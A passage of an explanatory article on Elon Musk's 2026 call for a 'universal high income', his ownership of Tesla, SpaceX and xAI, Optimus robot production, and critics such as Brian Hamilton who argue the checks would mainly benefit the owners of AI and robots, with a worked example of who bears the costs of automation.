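# The charge that Elon Musk's "universal high income" serves the owners of AI and robots

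## Musk's April 2026 call for a universal high income

Universal high income is Elon Musk's name for a government payment to everyone, large enough to live on comfortably without a job. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and SpaceX, a rocket company that now also builds AI, and for about ten years he has predicted that machines will take over much of human work. On April 17, 2026, he called for such payments in a post on X, the social network he owns, describing checks from the federal government as "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI". Evidently expecting an objection about inflation, he added that prices would not rise because the output of AI and robots would be "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

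Musk pinned the post to the top of his account, as Fox Business noted in *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. The Washington Times (2026), in an article produced with AI assistance, put its reach at more than 32 million views and 126,000 likes within hours. (The philosopher Karl Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, dates the post to Thursday, April 16. The difference is probably one of time zones.)

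Most of the replies that journalists quoted were hostile. Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist who formerly advised India's finance minister, wrote that AI would create new jobs in the medium term, as earlier technologies had, and that Musk's plan would bankrupt any government that tried it. Fox Business wrote that "many economists" disagreed with Musk, though Sanyal is the only one it quoted. The conservative commentator Justin Haskins objected that the checks would give Washington more power over ordinary people, and the influencer Richard Heart warned that a government could withhold them for political reasons. Another account, The Vigilant Fox, argued that a check cannot replace the sense of purpose people get from work. Andrew Yang, who ran for the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020 on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult, was friendlier, writing that AI would clearly end up funding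 a universal income and that it should happen soon. None of the people the two outlets quoted in this first round asked who would own the robots.

Musk did not say how large the checks would be, who would qualify, how often they would come, when they would start or where the money would come from. The Washington Times took the proposal to mean payments to Americans whom AI had put out of work, while eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) describes recurring checks for every citizen. These readings differ by hundreds of millions of recipients. The word "universal" supports eWeek's reading, but the stated purpose of dealing with unemployment supports the Washington Times's.

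### How it differs from a basic income

Musk was adapting an older idea, universal basic income (UBI), which is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no requirement to prove need or to work. Most proposals keep the sum small. Morris (2016), in *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*, described it as enough for basic housing and food but little more. People who find work add their wages to the payment, and most would want to, because the payment alone provides only a meager living.

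Musk keeps the form of UBI but raises the amount, which also changes its purpose. A basic income guarantees a minimum to people who mostly go on working. Fox Business observes that many supporters of a universal high income want to eliminate the need to work. A government willing to raise taxes enough could fund a modest basic income from what the country produces today, but Musk's version relies on production that does not exist yet. Hilotin, in *Elon Musk*, lists some of the prerequisites: far more capable AI, humanoid robots cheap and reliable enough for mass use, a huge expansion of automated manufacturing, and plentiful energy and computing power.

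Musk came closest to saying how high the income would be when X users asked him how everybody could afford luxuries such as a penthouse. He replied that everyone could have one "if they want", because output would be "several orders of magnitude higher than today's economy". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three would make the economy a thousand times its present size. Rich economies usually grow by 2 or 3 percent a year, but output would have to grow by about 41 percent a year to reach that size in twenty years, or double every year to reach it in ten.

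The penthouse is also an awkward example, because robots might build many excellent apartments but cannot put them all on the top floor. Pratyush Rai, who heads Merlin AI, objected that if everyone receives a high income, everyone still competes for the same houses, land and schools. Musk may only have meant that everyone could have a luxurious home. Rai's objection would then still apply to the supply of land and good locations, which more factory output would do little to increase.

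### Why Musk expects no inflation

Prices rise when spending grows faster than the supply of goods. If a government prints money and hands it out while production stays flat, each dollar buys less. In his second sentence, Musk claims that production will grow too. If the checks doubled the money in circulation while robots tripled the supply of goods, and people kept spending their money at the same pace, there would be fewer dollars for each item on sale and prices would fall by about a third. On this reasoning, as the Miami Herald explained in *Elon Musk has a shocking message on AI and robots*, falling prices are a bigger danger than rising ones.

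The wording also suggests that Musk had newly created money in mind for at least part of the cost. Tax-funded checks move existing money from some people to others without adding to the money supply, so he would otherwise have had no reason to mention "the increase in the money supply". His later remarks mostly fit this. In a June 2026 post reported by American Bazaar (2026), he wrote that it would be better "just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury". In July he told The Economist that governments should simply issue people checks, since deflation would be the larger problem.

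In that July interview, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk thought that a world without jobs might need large-scale redistribution of wealth, and he said he was fine with paying "trillions in tax". He also said that money would be irrelevant within about ten years. These positions are hard to combine into a plan. If money is about to stop mattering, a promise to pay trillions in tax means little, and so does a promise to hand out money. People would need the checks in the years before then, and Musk has not said whether taxes or newly created money should fund them during that period.

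### Ten years of forecasts

Musk first discussed the subject publicly well before the current generation of AI. In a CNBC interview in November 2016, he said there was "a pretty good chance" that automation would lead to a universal basic income or something like it, and that he was not sure what else one would do. In 2018 he posted that a universal income would be necessary over time if AI took over most human jobs. He expressed a similar view in 2021, when he announced at a company presentation that Tesla was working on a robot and acknowledged that it would probably replace human workers.

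Musk introduced the word "high" in November 2023, while talking on stage in London with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, in the week of the UK's AI Safety Summit. He told Sunak that AI would eventually be able to do everything, reaching a point "where no job is needed", and that people would have a universal high income instead of a basic one. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) pointed out in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* that he did not explain the difference. Musk also said the result would be "somewhat of a leveler, an equalizer", which is a claim about distribution, but the only reason he gave for it was abundance.

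In May 2024, speaking by video link to the VivaTech conference in Paris, Musk put the chance of what he called a benign scenario at about 80 percent. In that scenario, he said, "probably none of us will have a job", there would be no shortage of goods or services, and everyone would have a universal high income. If things went badly with AI, he said, humanity would be in "deep trouble". Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*, noted that Musk set no date.

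In his 2023 and 2024 statements, Musk did not say who would pay the high income, which reads as something that comes with the machines. In April 2026 he called for the federal government to pay it through checks. Unlike his earlier forecasts, this proposal requires somebody to decide who bears the cost.

### The White House remarks of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a lunch at a White House summit with 30 technology executives, Musk stood beside President Donald Trump outside the West Wing and told reporters that by far the most likely outcome of AI was an age of abundance with a universal high income. He said robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present, including himself, could get. According to *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026), a reporter called out that people without jobs would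 not get that care, and Musk answered that jobs were going to change, as they always had.

His example was the human computer. Before electronic machines, buildings full of people calculated bank interest and other sums by hand, and he said nobody wants to go back to that. He cited the president's claim that unemployment had not risen and that demand for workers was strong. Kanchwala, in *Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance*, took him to be predicting that roles would evolve, not mass job loss.

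This differs greatly from "probably none of us will have a job". It is also in tension with the April post, which justifies the checks solely by the unemployment that AI will cause. The statements are consistent if jobs change for some years and disappear later. Hilotin reads the September remarks roughly this way, as a claim that demand for human labor could stay strong during a transition. But Musk did not make that distinction in the remarks that reporters quoted, and his example works against it. Electronic computers took over one occupation and left people thousands of others to move into, whereas the AI he described to Sunak could do everything, which would leave no other jobs to move into. Federal checks would have little mass unemployment to relieve if the September account is right. If the 2024 account is right, nearly everyone will depend on those checks, and the missing details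 about amount and funding become the most important part of the proposal.

By December Musk was back to the stronger forecast. In an interview with the podcaster Tim Pool, released on December 6, he predicted a "universal epic income" within five to ten years, according to Perfil's *Elon Musk proyecta un “ingreso épico universal” en reemplazo del salario* (2026). When Pool asked about wealth taxes, Musk replied that robots and superintelligence would make the matter irrelevant because everyone would have as many things as they wanted. He also said that "superintelligence robots" were the only way for the country to avoid going bankrupt, as Welch (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*. By Musk's account, then, the Treasury that is supposed to send the checks is heading for insolvency unless the robots arrive first.

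### No bill so far

Five months after the post, Musk had not offered an amount, eligibility rules, a source of funds, a timetable or draft legislation. In late September, Barrington (2026) reviewed Musk's statements in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* and concluded that they were a thought experiment, not US policy. Kanchwala's account of the White House summit a week later mentions no payment plan either. The Treasury could not act on Musk's suggestion by itself, because the Constitution lets it spend only what Congress has appropriated.

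Musk's 2026 proposal has a partial precedent, which never became law. In 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. That February Trump said he was considering paying 20 percent of DOGE's savings to Americans. The version in circulation promised up to $5,000 per tax-paying household. That figure assumed DOGE would reach its original target of $2 trillion in savings, a fifth of which is $400 billion, or $5,000 for each of 80 million households. The payments would have returned savings to taxpayers, whereas the 2026 checks are meant to replace lost wages.

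Some politicians have taken up related plans, though not Musk's. James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat in Texas, put an "AI dividend" at the center of his 2026 campaign. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center* (Knight, 2026) describes the plan as giving every citizen a share in the AI companies and their profits. It was a campaign promise, not a bill, and was based on ownership, which Musk's post does not mention.

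Musk has, however, promised to give away some ownership himself. SpaceX plans to put one new share into each active Trump Account, an investment account for American children, and Musk has pledged to add a second share from his own holdings once a restriction on selling them ends in June 2027. Perfil puts the initial value at about $18 billion across nearly 70 million accounts, or roughly $257 per child. The gift has real value, but it is made only once and is too small to count as a high income. MATR's *Elon Musk Giving Out SpaceX Shares As ‘Universal Basic Income’* (2026) presents it as a step toward "universal basic capital", in which people receive assets instead of a regular payment.

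Musk also has a personal stake in the future he predicts. The Economist wrote that his choice to be optimistic about AI "conveniently serves his own interests". The news site Semafor, in *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”*, called the proposal "the least he can do", given how much he stands to make once Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, starts replacing human workers.

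## What Musk owns and how automation would pay him

Tesla pays Musk no salary. In June 2026 he described his fortune to the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis as "some percentage ownership in companies that I built" (Rogelberg, *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money 'will stop being*, 2026). He would therefore profit from automation through a rise in the price of his shares, chiefly those in Tesla, which is developing the Optimus robot, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023.

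### Tesla, SpaceX and xAI

Musk is Tesla's largest shareholder. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report from spring 2026, lists 717 million shares as his at the end of 2025, or 20.3 percent of the company. That total includes 304 million shares he could buy at a fixed price under options from a 2018 pay award, which Delaware's Supreme Court reinstated in December 2025. Without the options, his stake was about 13 percent. The total excludes 424 million shares from a newer award, which he still has to earn.

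He owns far more of SpaceX and controls it outright. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) put his stake at about 42 percent in April 2026. SpaceX's sale of new shares to the public in June would have reduced that to about 40 percent. His share of the votes is roughly twice as large, because most of his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. investingLive (2026) reported that he held 93.6 percent of the ten-vote shares and 12.3 percent of the one-vote shares before the listing. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of all votes after the listing at about 82 percent, whether or not the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares. His ten-vote shares also let him choose a majority of the board.

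Musk holds the AI company xAI through SpaceX. xAI merged with X in March 2025, and SpaceX took over the combined business on February 2, 2026. Tesla also has a small interest, having bought about $2 billion of SpaceX shares in March 2026. It earned about $430 million in revenue from xAI in 2025, mostly by selling it large batteries. SpaceX's AI segment has so far lost money. It lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, while the satellite internet service Starlink brought in nearly 70 percent of 2025 revenue.

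SpaceX shares began trading on June 12, 2026. They opened at $150, above the offer price of $135, and closed at $160.95, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, according to the Space Foundation (2026). Rogelberg put Musk's net worth that day at more than $1.1 trillion, which made him the first person worth a trillion dollars. Less than two weeks later, a fall in technology shares took him below $1 trillion, as Compton reported in *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (2026). Burleigh reported in *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (2026) that he was back above it by October 6. About two weeks after that, Forbes Türkiye estimated his net worth at $923 billion in *Elon Musk’ın SpaceX hissesi vaadi bağışlarını 11 milyar dolara çıkaracak* (2026).

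### The 2025 Tesla pay award

On November 6, 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved an award that could give Musk up to 12 percent of the company's voting shares over ten years. More than 75 percent of the votes cast were in favor. The pay consultancy Meridian (2025) noted that ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on such votes, had recommended voting against it.

The award has 12 equal stages of about 35.3 million shares. To earn the first, Musk must raise Tesla's market value to $2 trillion and meet any one of 12 operational targets. The second requires $2.5 trillion and any two targets, and so on up to $8.5 trillion and all 12. Tesla averages its market value over six months as well as over 30 days, so a brief jump in the share price does not count. Four of the operational targets concern products:

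- 20 million vehicles delivered
- 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software
- 1 million robots delivered
- 1 million robotaxis in commercial operation

The other eight are targets for annual profit, rising from $50 billion to $400 billion, and Musk must reach $400 billion in three separate years. Profit here means adjusted EBITDA, which excludes interest, taxes, depreciation and pay in shares, among other things.

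Musk could earn 11 of the 12 stages without delivering a million robots, because he can meet the targets in any order. In practice he would probably need either robots or robotaxis to earn many of those stages. Tesla's operating profit for the third quarter of 2026 was $718 million, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Adjusted EBITDA would be higher, but still far below $50 billion a year.

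Musk can vote each stage's shares as soon as he earns them. He does not fully own them until 2033 at the earliest, and he normally has to remain a senior executive until then. Tesla will deduct $334.09 from the value of each share unless he pays that amount in cash, so he profits only from any value above that amount. If he earned the shares in all 12 stages, his stake would rise to nearly 29 percent. At a market value of $8.5 trillion, the new shares would be worth roughly $800 billion after the deduction, assuming the number of Tesla shares otherwise stays about the same.

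As of spring 2026 he had earned none of them. Forbes Türkiye reports that his 2025 stock pay from Tesla came to $158 billion, but this is a value on paper. Tesla granted him two awards that year. He forfeited one in April 2026, after he regained the 2018 options, and he still has to earn the other.

The votes may matter to Musk as much as the money. Tesla said its directors had designed the forfeited award to give him "the voting influence that Mr. Musk had stated that he desires". If money becomes irrelevant, as he predicts, a large block of votes in a company that makes robots would still give him a say over what the robots do.

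### What another $1 trillion would be worth to him

Suppose investors come to believe in Optimus and add $1 trillion to Tesla's market value. On the end-of-2025 figures, Musk's 20.3 percent stake would gain about $203 billion before tax. About $117 billion would come from shares he already held and $86 billion from his options, each of which gains a dollar for every dollar the share price rises because the price he pays for the share is fixed. If the increase took Tesla from $1.5 trillion to $2.5 trillion and he met two operational targets, he would also earn the first two stages of the award. Those shares would be worth another $20 billion to $25 billion after the deduction. Tesla's other shareholders would together gain about $800 billion.

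Share prices can rise in expectation of profits, but Tesla would eventually have to earn those profits for its shares to keep the gain. A factory that replaces a worker with a robot pays the robot's maker instead of the worker. If this happened across the economy, less of national income would go to workers as pay (the labor share) and more would go to owners as profit, rent and interest (the capital share).

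Tesla would receive only part of the gain from that shift. If several companies sold equally good robots, they would have to compete on price, and much of the gain would go to the factories that bought the robots and to those factories' customers. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Lambert (2026) judges that two rivals, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Hyundai's Boston Dynamics, look at least as far along as Tesla.

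### Where Optimus stands

Musk wants Optimus to account for 80 percent of Tesla's value. As of October 2026, Tesla had reported no revenue from Optimus, and its third-quarter report gave no figures for output or orders.

Musk's production forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2025 he expected Tesla to build a first "legion" of robots that year and told employees it would try to make about 50,000 in 2026, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk reiterates his most optimistic prediction yet with “UHI” forecast* (2025). That is about 960 a week. In September 2026 Tesla was making several hundred a week, Lambert reported in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (2026). The hands broke, suppliers could not keep up, and the AI could not apply what it had learned to unfamiliar tasks.

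On October 21 Tesla announced that it had started producing its Optimus robot in the part of its Fremont, California, factory that used to build the Model S and Model X. The line has a planned capacity of one million robots a year, which Musk told investors would take at least a year to reach. He expected the first deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027, for industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock, and warned investors not to expect large sales that year. In early December he forecast large-scale production for around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says*.

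Tesla has several problems to solve before then. The hand is among the hardest, because the fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects and tough enough to survive constant wear. Musk also wants to be sure the robot does not wear out after a month of use. Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can hold up the line. Tesla's cars collect driving data from their owners' trips, but the company has no comparable fleet of robots to supply training data, so it plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. At recent production rates, building even 10,000 would take months.

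Tesla is therefore far from the robot target in Musk's pay award. At 500 robots a week, it would need about 38 years to deliver a million, though at the full planned rate it would need only one year. Semafor expects Musk to gain a lot from Optimus, but that gain depends on a product that does not yet work well enough to sell.

### Four ways that state payments could help an owner

Musk's shares give him an interest in automation, but not necessarily in government checks. A factory would pay Tesla the same price for a robot whether or not the worker it replaced received money from the Treasury. The self-interest charge holds that Musk's proposal benefits him and other owners of AI and robots at the public's expense. For that to be true, the checks, or the promise of them, must give the owners more than they would have gained anyway. That could happen in at least four ways.

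The most familiar argument is that checks would keep people spending after they lose their wages. Without that money, people would buy fewer cars and internet subscriptions, and factories with fewer buyers would order fewer robots. But the owners gain from the checks only if somebody else pays for most of them. Suppose Tesla's shareholders paid $100 in tax, and the recipients spent all of it on Tesla products that earn 20 cents of profit on the dollar. The shareholders would get $20 back and be $80 worse off. In reality they would lose more, since most of the money would go to landlords, supermarkets and other businesses.

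This argument depends on who would fund the checks and how much of the money would reach the owners' companies. Musk has not settled how the checks would be funded. The economist Ioana Marinescu, who has studied basic income, worries that the people who benefit from AI will ask afterwards why they should pay "for all these people's problems", though she adds that nobody yet knows exactly who will win and lose. Rogelberg notes that many low-income recipients can increase their spending only modestly because of debt or poverty.

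Payments could also soften opposition to automation. Voters, unions and regulators can delay robots and robotaxis, but they may be less inclined to if displaced workers can expect a comfortable income. The promise alone might be enough, at least for a while. Supporting the charge would require evidence that opposition slows companies like Tesla and that hearing about a payment changes people's minds. An experiment could test the second point by telling only some participants about the payment and then asking all of them about automation. Rao (2026), in *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child*, placed Musk's gift of shares in the context of tech firms' efforts to win over an increasingly skeptical public. That is a plausible reading of the timing, but it does not establish what Musk intended or whether the gift worked.

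Checks might prevent a policy that would cost the owners more. A universal income leaves the robots with their present owners, whereas a public equity stake, meaning shares held by the government or a public fund, would give the public part of the profits. A heavy wealth tax would take part of the owners' wealth. If voters accepted checks instead, Musk could pay higher taxes than he does today and still be better off than under the costlier policy. To support this version of the charge, critics would have to show that such a policy had a real chance of passing and that the offer of checks reduced that chance. Evidence that Musk or his companies had lobbied against the policy would also help.

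His remarks about taxes to The Economist in July and to Tim Pool in December support different conclusions. In October, shortly before he promised SpaceX shares to American children, he urged Anthropic, a rival AI company, to distribute shares directly to the public, according to Nitzberg's *Elon Musk pledges to give every child in America a SpaceX share* (2026). This is some evidence against the idea that he opposes any spread of ownership, though giving each child a share would still leave him in control of SpaceX.

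Finally, talk of abundance could raise share prices, which would enrich Musk even if Congress never sent a check. When Tesla (2025) asked shareholders to approve his pay award, it said its plan aimed at "Sustainable Abundance" and that keeping Musk would help create "staggering amounts of shareholder value". Musk also used the phrase "sustainable abundance" in a 2025 post promising everyone a universal high income, along with the best medical care, food, homes and transport. The timing of his April 2026 call is also suggestive. SpaceX had filed confidentially on April 1 for a stock market listing, a little over two weeks before he posted, and its shares began trading eight weeks after his post.

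The shared wording shows that Tesla uses the idea of abundance to present itself to investors, but not that the promise of a universal income moves the share price. Investors can expect a million robots without having any view on federal checks, and some might take a warning of mass unemployment as a sign that higher taxes are coming. A proper test would compare Tesla's share price with the wider market after such statements, leaving out days when the company had other news. The timing is weaker evidence than it appears, because Musk had been making similar predictions since 2023, long before the listing.

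### Musk's support before Optimus and xAI

The best evidence against a selfish motive is how early Musk took up the idea. When he told CNBC in November 2016 that automation would probably lead to a basic income, xAI would not be founded for more than six years, and Tesla would not announce its robot until 2021. He cannot have adopted the idea to help sell products that did not exist. But he already had a financial interest in automation in 2016, because Tesla was working on self-driving cars, which could replace people who drive for a living. His pay award now includes a target of one million robotaxis.

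His early support is good evidence that he sincerely expects people to need the payments. It is much weaker evidence about why he now favors checks over other ways of sharing the gains, because in 2016 he was making a forecast and did not have to choose between them. He could sincerely expect the need and still prefer checks because they suit his investments.

An offer that cost Musk a large part of his wealth would be more informative. The closest he has come is a promise to give SpaceX shares of his own to American children. *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America* (Berkowitz, 2026) valued the pledge at nearly $11 billion, a little over 1 percent of the $923 billion that Forbes Türkiye estimated he was worth at the time.

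## The charge as Semafor, The Hill and others made it

Critics began to question Musk's motives within days of his April 2026 post, but their objections differed. Semafor remarked that he owed the public a payment, and members of Congress doubted that he would help fund one. Of these critics, only the entrepreneur Brian Hamilton made the full self-interest charge, arguing in The Hill, a Washington political newspaper, that the checks would make the public pay for damage that AI companies cause.

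Semafor's remark that the payment was "the least he can do" is one sentence in a short item. It implies that Musk would owe people something, but not that the checks would benefit him or that others would pay for them. Semafor mainly objected that such proposals show "a lack of imagination". It argued that people have never used new tools just to go on living as before, so they will find new things to do and value once machines take over the old work. One example it gave was the NFT, a digital collectible that briefly sold for large sums.

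The two parts of the item fit together poorly. Semafor expects Musk to grow rich because Optimus will replace "all human jobs", but if people keep finding paid work that robots cannot do, he will earn less and fewer people will need a check. It is easier to find something to do than to find someone who will pay for it. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked workers in four countries how they would spend their time if they could no longer do their job but kept an income. Of those who worked mainly for pay and benefits, 79 percent chose leisure or travel, while 55 percent of those who cared most about status would look for another job, start a business or do something similar.

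### Doubts in Congress

Semafor's *Progressives skeptical of tech billionaires’ UBI support* (2026) reported the reactions of several House Democrats a week after the post. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York was skeptical about the billionaires' "willingness to pay or incur the taxes necessary", and added that those taxes would have to target AI. Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey, who had introduced a bill for a basic income pilot, said of the billionaires' support, "I don't think it's out of charity. It's out of business." Ilhan Omar of Minnesota, who had sponsored a similar bill, was more welcoming and thought it important for people like the billionaires to join the effort.

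Ocasio-Cortez's doubt is about money, so Musk could answer it by backing a particular tax. Representative Ro Khanna of California had already asked him whether he would pay "a modest trillionaire and billionaire tax" to fund checks for working families, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported on the day of the post. Khanna suggested starting with the $3,000 payment that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed for families earning under $150,000. Musk later told The Economist that he was fine with paying "trillions in tax", which partly answers the question, but he has not said whether taxes should fund the checks.

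Watson Coleman doubts Musk's motives, which are harder to settle. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, shares that doubt. He told the Washington Post that Musk's post was "a marketing tactic", as quoted in Slashdot's *Tech CEOs Call for a Universal Basic Income*, although he had good reason to welcome so famous an ally. Neither he nor Watson Coleman offered evidence of what Musk was thinking.

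### Hamilton's argument

Hamilton founded Sageworks, a financial technology company now called Abrigo. His op-ed of May 2, 2026, *Musk's 'universal high income' serves tech oligarchs more than workers*, interprets Musk's proposal as payments to people who lose their jobs to AI, not to everyone. He writes that success in business does not make someone an authority on economics. He also disputes the forecast behind the proposal. The mix of jobs in America has been changing since the country's founding, he writes, and there is little evidence so far that AI is changing it faster than the Industrial Revolution did. He calls the claim that it will "a hypothesis, not a fact".

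The comparison is less reassuring than Hamilton suggests. Khanna used the same period as a warning, saying that British workers' wages fell for 60 years while the country grew rich. Economic historians more often say that wages stagnated, but either way many workers died before they benefited.

Hamilton next argues that payments would weaken initiative. If governments had offered them in the mid-19th century, he thinks, people would have waited for handouts instead of learning new skills. Some modern evidence supports him. Ryan Bourne, an economist at the libertarian Cato Institute, told Semafor that people in US basic income trials worked less and had more leisure, with little sign that they became more entrepreneurial. A payment that keeps people at home reduces what the country produces if employers need workers, but much less so if machines have taken the jobs.

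Hamilton then says the people warning that "the sky will fall" are the ones who will profit if everyone else believes them. He does not explain how they would profit, but apart from any effect on share prices, an employer who fears that rivals will soon halve their payrolls may rush to buy AI.

Fear can also hurt those companies. In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, joined Sanders in introducing a bill to ban AI models that could surpass human cognition, according to Common Dreams (2026). Casar and Sanders expect AI companies to eliminate a great many jobs and want to prevent that. So people without a stake in AI also predict mass job loss. Musk's stake is a reason to give his forecast less weight, but it does not show that he is wrong.

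Hamilton's next point is the most important for the self-interest charge. If government payments cushion the loss of jobs, Hamilton writes, "it could reduce resistance to rapid automation", which would benefit the companies that build and sell the technology. Casar makes nearly the same argument from the left, saying that Silicon Valley is offering "a little bit of UBI" to make high unemployment "more tolerable". He thinks giving everyone some money could be good in itself, but objects to heading toward 10 or 20 percent unemployment so that a few people can become very rich.

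Hamilton compares Musk to a man on trial who serves as his own jury. This exaggerates Musk's power, because Congress would have to approve the checks. A closer comparison would be a defendant's expert witness, who has an obvious interest but may still be right.

Hamilton ends by arguing that, even if Musk's forecast came true, AI companies should not pass the "negative externalities" of their products (the costs that fall on other people) to the government. If a company's technology takes people's jobs, he wants the company to pay those people "from your own pocket, not my pocket".

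### Doubting the job losses and charging for them

Hamilton doubts that AI will cause unusual job losses, but he wants its makers to pay for them if it does. On this reading, his demand would cost the companies little if he is right about AI and a lot if Musk is.

Hamilton's objection about initiative counts against his own remedy, because if a government check would make people stop looking for work, a check of the same size from Tesla would too. His historical example in the op-ed also fits that remedy poorly. He admires how 19th-century workers adapted to the factories, but the factory owners did not compensate the craftsmen they put out of business, and he does not suggest that they should have.

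He is also vague about which company should pay. "You created the technology", he tells Musk, which suggests that the robot's maker should. But the firm that buys the robot decides to replace its workers and keeps at least part of the savings. The buyer's decision may not depend much on which company the government charges. If Tesla had to pay for each job a robot replaced and added that to the robot's price, the buyer would face the same total cost.

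### Who bears the loss

Suppose a firm pays 100 workers $50,000 a year each, or $5 million in total. Machines could do the same work for $3 million a year, saving the firm $2 million. If none of the workers finds another job, together they lose $5 million a year. If they all find jobs at $35,000, each loses $15,000 a year, for a total of $1.5 million.

The table shows the yearly gains and losses if nobody compensates the workers, if taxpayers compensate them in full, and if the government charges the firm for the workers' full loss and gives them the money. It leaves out the value of free time and the cost of collecting taxes.

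| | Firm | Workers | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No worker finds a job** | | | | |
| No payment | +$2m | −$5m | 0 | −$3m |
| Tax-funded checks | +$2m | 0 | −$5m | −$3m |
| Charge on the firm | 0 (keeps its workers) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **All find jobs at $35,000** | | | | |
| No payment | +$2m | −$1.5m | 0 | +$0.5m |
| Tax-funded checks | +$2m | 0 | −$1.5m | +$0.5m |
| Charge on the firm | +$0.5m | 0 | 0 | +$0.5m |

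Tax-funded checks support the workers but don't change the firm's decision to automate. When no worker finds a job, the public spends $5 million a year so that the firm can save $2 million. Hamilton objects to this situation, and he has a good case here. A charge of $5 million would make the firm keep its workers, since automating would cost it $3 million more than it saved.

Any charge above $2 million, or $20,000 per job, stops the firm from automating. If the charge equals the workers' loss, the firm automates only if at least 86 of the 100 find $35,000 jobs, which keeps the loss below $2 million.

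Taxing the firm's profits would have a different effect from charging it for each lost job. A 50 percent tax on the savings would leave the firm with $1 million, so it would still automate. The Treasury would get the other $1 million, enough to cover two-thirds of the workers' losses if they all found $35,000 jobs and a fifth if none did. A tax on billionaires like the one Khanna suggested would likewise shift some of the cost of the checks to people like Musk without giving the firm much reason to keep its workers.

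A charge on automation can also do harm. In the lower half of the table, automation leaves the country $500,000 a year better off, and a charge set too high would prevent that gain. Ioana Marinescu says in Rogelberg (2026), *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional*, that taxing the winners from AI would slow its adoption. Whether slower adoption is a drawback depends on how the displaced workers fare.

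The government would also have to work out which jobs AI had eliminated. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), many of the companies announcing large AI layoffs were in financial distress or had hired too many people in 2021 and 2022. It recommends improving ordinary unemployment insurance, which does not depend on the cause of a layoff, rather than creating a special program for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Some of the people AI harms may never have had the job, so they would have no former employer to charge. Bourne cites research by Anthropic that found no rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, but slower hiring of young workers.

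### Why economists distinguish job loss from pollution

A factory whose smoke dirties the sheets at a neighboring laundry destroys something of value, and nobody gains from the dirt. Economists generally agree that making the factory pay leads to a better outcome, because its owner then takes the damage into account. If the laundry instead loses its customers to a cheaper rival, its owner may lose just as much money, but the customers gain. Economists call this effect a pecuniary externality, and many see no reason to charge the rival for it, because the loss comes through prices and other people receive a matching benefit.

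Job loss often resembles the second case. If pay reflects what people produce, the 100 workers produce $3.5 million a year in their new jobs. The machines cost only $3 million, so the country gains $500,000 by using them and letting the workers move. The other $1.5 million the firm saves used to go to the workers and now goes to the owners, or to customers if competition forces prices down. Fairness may be a good reason to compensate the workers, but on this view the firm has not wasted anything. A rule that charged firms for every such loss would apply to most new technology, presumably including the financial software Hamilton built his company on.

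This reasoning assumes that the workers find other jobs. If they stay unemployed, the country spends $3 million on machines to do work they could have done, and the loss looks more like pollution.

Even when everyone finds work, firms can automate too much. In the example, the workers each earned $15,000 more than other employers would pay them. Such premiums can come from union contracts or from employers paying extra to keep their staff. The firm compares the cost of the machines with the $5 million it pays in wages, not with the $3.5 million the workers could produce elsewhere, so it would still automate if the machines cost $4 million. It would save $1 million and the workers would lose $1.5 million, leaving the country $500,000 worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that automation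 may disproportionately target jobs with such premiums.

A charge of $15,000 per job would fix the problem, because the firm would still buy the $3 million machines but not the $4 million ones. But not every premium justifies a charge. If the extra $15,000 made up for danger or night shifts, the workers would lose less by moving than their pay suggests. This may be true of some of the industrial jobs Musk has in mind for the first Optimus robots.

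Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that workers are also customers, so a firm that lays off its staff reduces its rivals' sales as well as its own. In their model, each lost job reduces sales by λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, η is the share of lost pay that workers recover through new jobs or benefits, and λ is the share of their income that they spend in the industry. With N identical firms, each bears only 1/N of the loss.

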